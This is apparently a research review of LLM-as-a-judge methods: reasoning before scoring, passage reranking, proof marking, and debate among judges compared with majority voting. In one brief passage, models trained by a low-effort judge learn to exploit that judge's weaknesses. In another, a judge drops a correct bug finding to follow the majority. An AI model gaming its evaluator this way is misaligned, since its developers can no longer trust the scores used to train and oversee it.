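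When the small judges had to choose between two answers, by contrast, all three were more accurate with an explanation. Without one, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing answers takes more ability than scoring one, so the benefit of the explanation outweighs the lost detail. Asking the judge to score both answers in one prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench this way with no explanation, perhaps because giving two scores is itself an intermediate step.

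This removes much of the apparent conflict with the findings of Jayarao and colleagues, who also used RewardBench and asked small judges to choose between two answers. In both studies, small models choose better after reasoning.

Direct ranking gave a result closer to the one for scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rank lists of six or seven answers, either directly or after writing down its preference for every pair. The direct rankings agreed with the reference on 86.8% of pairs from MT-Bench, compared with 83.7% for the rankings that followed pairwise preferences. On RM-Bench, which has six answers to each prompt, the figures were 69.9% and 62.4%. However, the direct rankings also showed the most position bias.

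The study used only one wording for each kind of prompt. Its explanations were short, so it can't show the effect of long reasoning on a score.

### A better classifier can be a worse ranker

Search is a good place to look for that effect because search systems often rank passages by the probability a model assigns to "yes, this is relevant". In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same Qwen2.5 models on the same roughly 386,000 examples. One version learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately, while the other learned to reason first, using examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Both then reordered the top 100 passages from a keyword search.

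The researchers also switched off reasoning in the version trained to reason, by inserting a line indicating that it had already finished thinking. The table shows average NDCG@10 for the version that never reasons, the version that reasons, and the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off.

| Model size | Web search: never / reasons / switched off | BRIGHT: never / reasons / switched off |
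|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.613 / 0.559 / 0.567 | 0.190 / 0.156 / 0.116 |
| 3 billion | 0.615 / 0.578 / 0.583 | 0.246 / 0.236 / 0.234 |
| 7 billion | 0.624 / 0.574 / 0.588 | 0.310 / 0.278 / 0.308 |

The models that never reason did best in every row. This is more surprising for BRIGHT than for ordinary web search, because BRIGHT's queries were chosen to require reasoning. Reasoning helped at all three sizes in only one of BRIGHT's twelve subjects, competition mathematics, where scores were very low either way. The two smaller sizes are of little practical interest on BRIGHT, because the keyword search they started from already scored 0.270. At 7 billion parameters, switching the reasoning off closed nearly all of the gap.

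In one example of this problem, the query was "how to help a jammed finger", and the passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant" and didn't cover other treatments. But it had to end with true or false, and it answered "true" with a probability of 0.999. The model that never reasons gave the same passage 0.374. A passage that fully explained how to treat a jammed finger could hardly have scored higher than the reasoning model's 0.999, which left almost no room to rank it above this one.

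The example is typical. On one set of web searches, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave almost no passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. For the version that never reasons, 11% of scores fell in that range, and for the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, 21% did.

Reasoning improved the same model's yes-or-no verdicts, even though its rankings were better without reasoning. Jedidi and colleagues measured the verdicts with F1, which combines the share of accepted passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that the model accepts. Over the five sets of web searches, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1 out of 100 with reasoning and 58.4 without it.

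Four passages are enough to show how both can be true. Suppose the first two count as relevant and the cut-off is 0.5.

| Passage | First judge's score | Second judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the query fully | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Answers most of it | 0.999 | 0.70 |
| Touches on the subject | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The first judge classifies all four passages correctly but can't separate the full answer from the partial one, or the related passage from the unrelated one. The second judge misclassifies the third passage but puts all four in the right order. Classification only requires placing each passage on the correct side of a threshold, while ranking also requires ordering the passages on each side. NDCG@10 gives the most weight to order near the top, where the first judge can't tell the full answer from the partial one.

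This only partly explains why the models trained without reasoning did best, because they also classified better, with a higher F1.

Averaging scores over several runs can restore some of the lost detail. When Jedidi and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model eight times on each passage, 20% of the averaged scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. NDCG@10 rose from 0.574 to 0.592 on web search and from 0.278 to 0.307 on BRIGHT. A borderline passage gets different scores in different runs, so the average reflects how borderline it is. Still, averaging eight runs did no better than running a model once without reasoning.

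### Can better training fix it?

*Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models or poor training examples could explain these results. It compared models trained to reason with the same models trained to answer directly, using seven Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, two sets of example reasoning (one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Gemini 3 Pro) and three test sets. The direct version won 41 of the 42 comparisons. The Gemini examples were longer and more thorough, but they didn't help.

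Before any training for search, the results were more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on BRIGHT with reasoning (0.153 against 0.111), and the smallest Qwen3 model couldn't follow the instructions without it. But reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score on one set of web searches from 0.677 to 0.585.

Chen and colleagues then tried to improve the reasoning models, first by using reinforcement learning to reward correct true-or-false verdicts. In eight of nine tests, the retrained models classified at least as well as the direct models. Their rankings also improved but remained 0.003 to 0.037 behind in NDCG@10, the same split between classifying and ranking as before.

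Second, they trained the models to give a relevance grade from 0 to 4 along with the verdict, so that the models could rate a passage as partly relevant. Both kinds of model got better. In the web search results, the gap between them shrank at every model size, although the paper's text describes it as no narrower. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one test set, it fell from 0.118 to 0.020. So the yes-or-no question seems to have caused a good part of the gap, though the direct model stayed ahead.

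The third repair gave the reasoning to a separate model, which read it and then scored the passage. That also left a gap.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that written reasoning can't express all the detail in the model's internal estimate, so a score based on that text loses some of it. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B to give its verdict twice, once before the reasoning and once after. The two verdicts were the same word, but the model's probabilities for them produced different rankings. On one set of web searches, ranking by the first verdict scored 0.727 and ranking by the second scored 0.682.

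The test is suggestive, but its result has another possible explanation. When the model gives its second verdict, the first is already in its context. If training taught it to repeat the first verdict, its probabilities would be extreme regardless of the reasoning. A version with only the final verdict would avoid this problem.

Neither search study tested pairwise comparison or direct ranking, so the results apply only to scoring one passage at a time. They also depend on the program reading the model's probabilities, which carry finer information than the written score. A developer who sees only the written score therefore has less to lose from reasoning.

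Models that judge mathematical proofs show a similar gap between classifying and ranking, even when they all reason. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), models marked 200 attempts at Olympiad problems, with a correct solution supplied. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 85.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rank correlation with the human marks was 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Claude. Someone who only needs to filter proofs could therefore use GPT-OSS-120B, but the need to find the best proof would be a reason to pay about 100 times as much for Claude.

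### How much reasoning is enough?

Many current models offer several levels of reasoning effort, so the choice is often between less reasoning and more. More effort doesn't reliably improve the judgment. In Grayzel's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.0% of the human decisions at both its default and high settings, while the cost for 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Its rank correlation with the human marks was 0.71 at the default setting and 0.70 at the high one. Effort made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B, so the best setting may depend on the judge.

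A broader test had much the same result. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very hard questions. The judges were given the correct answer to each question. Raising their reasoning effort from low to medium changed a judge's accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. It changed about 2% of all verdicts, and 13.5% of those on the 47 answers on which the judges disagreed most. Replacing the judge with another model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on those 47 answers.

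This is weaker evidence against effort than it looks. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, so there was little room for improvement. The prompt also gave them the correct answer, as in *SLMJury*, which left them much less to work out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the tested set-ups agreed. Low effort still involves some reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a judge can do without reasoning.

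More reasoning effort can even make a judge's decisions worse. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used GPT-5.6 models to judge each step taken by AI agents that operate a computer. The judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little. When judging whether the agent's next goal was achievable, the two larger models generally got worse with more effort because they became too optimistic. Mao and colleagues saw a comparable effect in school mathematics, where telling Gemini 3 Pro to verify a student's answer before marking it led to more large errors.

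More reasoning effort helped on other parts of the same test. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the agent's goal almost as well as people did (97.0 against 98.4 out of 100). The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less.

The case for longer reasoning is stronger when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning at different levels of effort. The version that learned from longer reasoning was the better judge. The researchers then used each version to train other models. Models trained by the low-effort judge learned faster to earn high scores from it, but they exploited their judge's weaknesses more and ended up weaker than models trained by the medium-effort judge.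 A judge's small weaknesses can matter much more in training than in a one-off ranking, because the model being trained has thousands of attempts to find them.

### Changed verdicts on moral questions

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can tell whether reasoning changed a model's judgment, but not whether it improved it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios, including runaway trolleys, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no judgment on each scenario three times in its instant mode and three times in its thinking mode, and the majority answer in each mode counted as its judgment.

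Overall, the five models agreed with one another about equally in both modes. Their agreement was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

At least one model disagreed with the others on 21 scenarios in instant mode. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs among the five models agreed before reasoning, and 6.7 agreed after it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Taken alone, the overall increase has a 2.6% probability of arising by chance, but it is not significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

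Reasoning may also not explain all of the rise in agreement on the 21 scenarios, because Madur picked them for the models' disagreement in instant mode. The models agreed completely on the other 79, so agreement there could only stay the same or fall. Any second measurement that changed a few verdicts would tend to show more agreement on the disputed scenarios and less on the settled ones. Since overall agreement barely changed, new disagreements on the settled scenarios must have cancelled most of the gain. Some verdicts might have changed on a second run even without new information or extra reasoning. A fairer test would use one set of instant answers to choose the disputed scenarios and another as the baseline for measuring change.

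Even real convergence wouldn't mean the judgments had improved, because the models could all be converging on the same mistake. Madur wrote the scenarios alone and didn't collect human judgments to compare with the models' answers.

The amount of change differed between models, and so did the amount of reasoning.

| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdicts changed | Stated ethical framework changed |
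|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Madur used the lightest reasoning setting that each provider documents, or something close to it, yet Qwen wrote about 80 times as much reasoning as Claude. Turning on "thinking mode" therefore doesn't give every model the same treatment. Claude's reasoning averaged 33 tokens, only a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts don't show what longer reasoning would have done.

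Each model also gave an ethical framework for its judgment, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of duty. For all five models, the framework changed more often than the verdict. Most verdicts stayed the same, so someone who read only the explanations might overestimate how much reasoning had changed the models' moral judgments.

A test like this can only detect improvements in consistency. Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality, age or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on such details in three of the ten cases in instant mode and in one with reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from two to one. But when Madur reworded scenarios without changing their meaning, Claude and DeepSeek each gave both wordings the same verdict in all ten pairs in instant mode and in only nine after reasoning.

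## Does debate among judges beat a single judge or a vote?

Unlike a judge that reasons alone before answering, a judge in a debate also reads what other judges wrote, which may help it notice something it missed or lead it to abandon a correct verdict.

### One score, two possible debates

Suppose three judges score answer D to the sky question, the false one about the oceans, from 1 to 10. Each judge first works alone and gives a score with a reason:

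- The first judge gives it 2, because the sky is also blue over deserts far from any ocean.
- The second gives it 7, because the answer is clear and direct.
- The third gives it 7, because oceans do cover more than two thirds of the planet.

A program then shows each judge the other two scores and reasons, asks for an updated score, and takes the commonest one as the result. The exchange could go either way:

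| | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Updated scores, if the objection convinces the others | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Updated scores, if the first judge gives way | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A vote on the first scores gives D a 7. Discussion can correct that score, even though only one judge noticed the mistake. But discussion can also make the result worse. If two judges had started at 2, the third might have persuaded them both to change to 7. If all three scores differ, the program needs a median or an average instead of a vote.

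### Why a vote is the right comparison

A debate collects answers from several judges and lets them discuss those answers. Collecting several answers usually helps even without discussion. If judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. A study that reports 70% for one judge and 78% for a three-judge debate therefore hasn't shown that the discussion helped.

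To measure the effect of discussion, a researcher can compare the debate with a majority vote of the same judges. This needs no extra model calls, because the judges' first answers in the debate are already independent votes. However, the debate still uses more calls than the vote. Three judges that answer once and revise twice make nine judgments, against three for the vote. If each judge were right 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes would be right 90% of the time, even without discussion. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so extra votes help less in practice.

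### Evidence in favour of debate

Early evidence for debating judges came from ChatEval, a 2023 system in which several agents with different personas discussed an answer before scoring it. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reports that this raised the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge. The benefit shrank when all the agents had the same persona. Yu also describes later systems, with an added critic or a prosecutor and a defender, that agreed with people better than single-model methods did.

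None of these comparisons with a single judge separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having more judges. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, list ChatEval among the studies that reported gains over voting as well as over a single judge, but they suspect that part of such gains comes from programs misreading the agents' answers. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school mathematics problems. With the answer-reading rules from Du and colleagues' original debate study, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. When each agent had to write its final answer in a fixed format that the program could reliably find, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. ChatEval's gain may not have the same cause, but a program that misses correct answers can evidently change which method scores higher.

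In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) found that debate helped on about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The models had to say whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in a given country (yes, no or neither), and the prompt included the relevant local rule. Two small models answered with short reasons, commented on each other's answers and then gave final answers. If these differed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, read the exchange and decided. They tested all 21 pairings of seven small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

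| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small models, answering alone | 66.9% |
| Small models, after reviewing their own answers | 68.9% |
| Small models, after debating another model | 71.7% |
| Debate, with Gemma-2-27B settling disagreements | 76.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, answering alone | 79.2% |

Both debaters beat their own single-model results in 19 of the 21 pairings. The average relative improvement was 7.05%, or about 4.7 percentage points. There was no majority vote to compare with, but the second row controls for the number of calls. A model that reviews its own answer makes three calls, as does each debater, so debate's further gain of 2.8 points probably comes from reading another model's view.

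Aya-23 scored 65.8% alone and 77.5% after debating Llama-3, which scored only 63.7% alone, so the improvement didn't come simply from copying a better partner. But debate could also make a model much worse. Yi-1.5 fell from 70.7% to 54.8% after debating Aya-23.

Ki and colleagues emphasise that both debaters were right in 29.5% of cases at the start of the debate and in 63.7% at the end. Part of this rise made up for a poor start, however. The debaters' first answers, which came with a short explanation, were right at most 57.5% of the time on average, while the same models reached 66.9% when they gave only an answer.

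The last two rows of the table matter most for a developer. Gemma-2-27B was more accurate alone than the debates it settled were on average. The best debates did slightly better, at 79.7%, but Gemma reached 80.1% by reviewing its own answer. In a test with Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, final accuracy was highest with one round of debate and fell to between 78.5% and 79.5% with two to five rounds.

### Debate against a vote on seven benchmarks

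Choi and colleagues directly compared debate with voting, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot responses. They tested three kinds of debate. In the first, every agent read every other agent's answer. In the second, each agent read only some of the others' answers, and in the third, a central agent combined the answers in each round. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

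| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Majority vote of five | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |
| All read all: 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 0.7377 / 0.7112 / 0.7050 | 0.6929 / 0.6788 / 0.6761 |
| Each reads some: 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 0.7330 / 0.7218 / 0.7160 | 0.6990 / 0.6791 / 0.6752 |
| Central agent: 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 0.6551 / 0.6609 / 0.6672 | 0.6094 / 0.6053 / 0.5670 |

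Voting had the highest average for both models, although it used only five answers per question. Five agents that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15. With Qwen, all three kinds of debate did worse than a single agent when they ran for five rounds.

With Qwen, voting's lead over the best debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 0.99 and the two-round debate 0.76. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 0.732 and debate 0.734. Debate beat voting on four of the seven benchmarks by 1 to 3 points each, tied on one, and lost on arithmetic and school mathematics. With Llama, voting stays ahead even without arithmetic, averaging 0.697 against 0.672 for debate.

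Larger models gave similar results. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.943 on school mathematics by voting and 0.940 after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, voting and debate differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points on any of four benchmarks.

Nearly all of these tasks are question answering, where a majority vote can count definite answers, and none involves producing a ranking. The closest is a pairwise comparison of chatbot responses. Debate did slightly better than voting on this task for the two small models. In the debates where every agent read all the others, Qwen scored 0.497 to 0.507, compared with 0.487 by voting, and Llama scored 0.523 to 0.527, compared with 0.497. With only 300 pairs and results this close to a coin toss, the differences could easily be chance. For GPT-4, voting did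 slightly better, at 0.561 compared with 0.546 to 0.558.

### The argument that discussion adds nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why debate might not help. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.

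Suppose the weights add up to S, the agent's chance of being right is p, and it reads n answers from agents with the same chance. Its expected chance of being right after the exchange is

(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

For example, five agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five first answers are right. Adding these answers to each agent's weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If four answers are right, each agent's chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Over many debates, the gains and losses cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

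The formula describes single agents, but exchanging answers makes a vote slightly less accurate. In the same example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one exchange. The agents have all read the same answers by then, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

The proof assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents arranged in a ring or a line may not, because each sees different answers. If the agents are different models, each agent's chance of being right can change, but the group's combined weights still have the same property if all the agents start with equal total weight and read everyone's answers.

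The most debatable assumption is that agents update by counting answers and ignoring the reasons for them. Each answer an agent gives adds 1 to that answer's weight, whether it is correct and comes with a convincing proof or is a bad guess. Supporters of debate expect good arguments to win more often than bad ones, which the model rules out. It explains what happens if agents just count answers, but only experiments can show whether they do.

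The experiments partly fit the theory. Over five rounds of debate, the Qwen agents' average accuracy hardly changed on most benchmarks, though it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but the agents averaged only 54% in the first round of debate. The exchange seems to have made them worse, which the theory doesn't predict.

Choi and colleagues then tried to make debates favour correct answers. In one version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. In the two-round debate where all agents read one another's answers, both versions raised Qwen's average to about 0.763, still just below the vote's 0.769.

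When the program used the answer key to lock in every correct answer, the average after five rounds rose to 0.829. This rule would help even an agent that guessed at random, since every round gives it another chance to hit the right answer and keep it. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that agents often find the right answer and then lose it.

### Debates about correctness

Laddha and colleagues also tried debate on their task of marking solutions against a reference answer. Three small models judged each solution independently, then criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. The debate ended early if all three agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, the majority verdict was used.

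The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best vote, by Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, reached 89.61%. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.04%. Qwen3-4B is a much smaller model than Phi-4, so the 2.5-point gap between the debate and Phi-4 alone doesn't measure the effect of debate.

It is fairer to compare each debate with the accuracy of its debaters working alone. Qwen3-4B alone was right 87.81% of the time, and debate lowered that by 0.77 points. Debate among three copies of Phi-4-mini was 0.69 points less accurate than the model alone. The best debate among different models scored 84.52%, which was 3.29 points below its strongest member. With nearly 65,000 judgments per set-up, even the smaller losses are unlikely to be due to chance.

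Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can easily spread. The reference answer makes the task easier, which may also limit the value of discussion.

### Does debate make judges more biased?

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied debates about which of two answers is better. A judge scores both answers and gives its reasons. A critic, whose instructions encourage it to disagree, then attacks the judgment and offers its own. The judge can revise or keep its scores, and its scores after three rounds decide the winner.

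The researchers ran each debate with the original prompt and again with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the two answers, padded one with extra words, claimed that most people preferred one, or told the judge to work through the task before reading the answers. The share of verdicts that stayed the same measures how well the system resists each change.

Fewer verdicts stayed the same under each of the four changes with one round of debate than with none, in all nine pairings of a judge and a critic. Two more rounds made little difference overall. The next table shows the results of swapping the answers in pairs from MT-Bench. In the last two rows, the critic was a version of Qwen1.5-32B modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it.

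| Judge | Critic | No debate | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Modified Qwen | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Modified Qwen | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

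Ma and colleagues found that their debates were less consistent than a single judge, and they conclude that debate amplifies bias. Their measure can't fully support that conclusion, because a debate that changed verdicts at random would also leave fewer verdicts unchanged, and a critic told to disagree could easily add such noise. They didn't measure whether the debates were less accurate.

The results depended heavily on the choice of critic. With the modified Qwen as critic, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were more stable than without debate, and both judges improved slightly with each round. A critic that doesn't share the judge's fault may therefore help correct it.

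Ma and colleagues also tested a system without debate, in which several judges gave independent verdicts and another model read them all, then either picked the best or wrote its own. This was about as consistent as a single judge, usually within 2 points. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading those of all four judges, it was more consistent when the answers were swapped than it was alone (85.4% against 79.3% on a second dataset). So reading other judges' opinions doesn't necessarily make a verdict less stable. Arguing with a hostile critic may have caused the instability in the debates.

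### A panel with one body of evidence

The effect of debate can also vary from one benchmark to another. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 Chat agents decided whether a text supported a claim. One agent acted as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert on the subject. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again, and two matching verdicts decided the result. The table shows the accuracy of the panel and of a single GPT-5 mini judge.

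| Benchmark | Single judge | Panel | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with small edits) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed (four claims that must all hold) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (could be chance) |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (could be chance) |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (could be chance) |
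| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The single judge and the panel used different models, so we can't tell from the differences what debate alone contributed. The differences also depend on which model is the single judge. When Ji repeated the comparison with a reasoning model as the single judge, the difference went from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth. Ji doesn't report a vote by the same three agents.

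A smaller test comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion. On WiCE, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the agents could read the full history of the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. This is some evidence that letting the agents read one another helps, though it comes from a single benchmark.

Still, Ji found little sign that the second round brought in new ideas, as most of its arguments were very close in meaning to something from the first. The panel's gains and losses came largely from accepting or rejecting claims more readily. On VitaminC, it recognised 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge, and rejected unsupported ones about as well. On RAGTruth, it rejected more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. A shift like this helps if the single judge was too strict or too lenient, but otherwise it can do harm. Part of the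 shift may come from the difference between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 Chat.

Better instructions didn't remove most of the errors. Ji used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' prompts and tested seven new versions on 120 claims. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, entirely by giving a verdict on seven claims where the original panel had given none. With so many versions tested, that gain could be due to chance, although it was similar on a second set of claims. The panel got 49 of the 120 claims wrong with every version.

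### When debate should help

Several judges are worth more than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges that are each right 89% of the time erred independently, a majority would be right 96.6% of the time. The best vote in Laddha and colleagues' study reached only 89.61%, so its members must have failed mostly on the same items. They explain this with the variance of a panel's average error, which is

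ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's when the correlation is 0, 87% of it when the correlation is 0.8, and equal to it when the correlation is 1.

Having judges that make different mistakes helps a vote as much as a debate, though. Debate has an advantage over voting only when a judge in the minority is right and can convince the others, as in the sky example. This is more likely when the judge can point to something the others can check, such as a wrong step in a proof or a sentence in the source. On a matter of taste, judges have less reason to change their answers, apart from being outnumbered.

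Using different models is one way to get judges that make different mistakes, but it isn't enough to make debate help. In Ki and colleagues' study, the clearest gains from exchange came from pairs of different models. In Laddha and colleagues' study, however, debates among different models lost more accuracy than debates among copies of one model.

Giving one model several personas is cheaper, but the results are mixed. In Choi and colleagues' test, debate beat voting on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) with personas such as doctor and psychologist. It scored far below voting on school mathematics (80.3% against 93.7%) with personas such as mathematician and lawyer. In Ji's panel, the advocate and the expert made nearly the same mistakes on WiCE (their errors had a correlation of 0.93). The sceptic's errors were much less similar to the advocate's (0.29), but two matching verdicts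 settled the result, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the sceptic whenever they agreed.

Giving judges different evidence may be more useful than giving them different personas. If one judge has run a program and seen it fail, its report gives the others information they couldn't have worked out by rereading the code. Ji recommends giving agents different sources or tools, but none of these experiments tested that. A fair test would also include an alternative that uses less compute, in which a program collects all the evidence, shows it to every judge and takes a vote without discussion.

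Developers can also reserve debate for cases where it is likely to help. Ji trained a program to predict when further debate would do harm, based on the first verdicts, the agents' confidence and their disagreements. On WiCE, sending only the most promising 5% of claims to debate produced a gain of 0.6 points instead of a loss of about 2. In a separate trial with 50 claims per benchmark, selective debate used 24% to 45% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of accuracy, though a loss of a few points could easily go undetected in a trial that small.

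## What does debate change besides accuracy?

A panel's vote count gives information that its verdict alone doesn't. If seven judges vote 4–3 that a piece of code works, a developer has a reason to test it, but the developer will probably trust a 7–0 vote. Debate tends to turn split votes into unanimous ones, often without making the majority more likely to be right. One explanation is that judges conform to the majority.

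### Near-unanimity after one round

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven judges whether each of 600 solutions to coding problems was correct. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. The correct verdicts came from running each problem's full set of tests. Each judge first voted alone, then took part in three debate rounds. In each round, it anonymously received the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning, and voted again.

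When any judge's reply contained no readable verdict on a solution, Shu dropped that solution from then on. The table covers the 291 solutions that were never dropped.

| Round | Unanimous votes | Number of 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the previous round | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 39.5% | 10 | | 91.8% |
| Debate, round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate, round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
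| Debate, round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The first round of debate produced 93% of the rise in unanimity. This took less than one changed verdict per solution on average, because nearly all the split votes had only one or two dissenters. The majority verdict changed from wrong to right on two solutions and never from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On a slightly larger set of 323 solutions, the judges changed 276 verdicts in the first round. In six of these changes, the other judges had split 3–3. Of the remaining 270, 260 (96.3%) went towards the majority the judge had seen. In one debate, a judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict with the explanation "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

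The share of verdicts that judges changed ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to about 26% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. The difference may partly reflect how accurate their first verdicts were, since a judge that makes more mistakes has more to correct.

### A second look without other judges

Debate also gives each judge another chance to think, which could change verdicts without conformity. To separate this effect from conformity, Shu repeated the first debate round with parts of it removed. The next table covers the 280 solutions that were usable in every version.

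| What the judge saw before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| (First verdicts) | 43.2% | |
| Nothing, only a request to take a careful second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| The others' verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The others' verdicts and reasons (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |

A second look alone produced most of the rise, so many dissenters must have moved towards a majority they couldn't see. The 96.3% figure by itself therefore isn't good evidence of conformity. A lone dissenter has often made a slip, and looking again may be enough to correct it.

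Showing judges the others' verdicts led more of them to agree. Adding the others' reasons raised unanimity by a further 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1), so the reasons probably had some effect. But full debate also lengthened the prompt, which could have changed verdicts too, and the 400-character limit may have cut off the best arguments.

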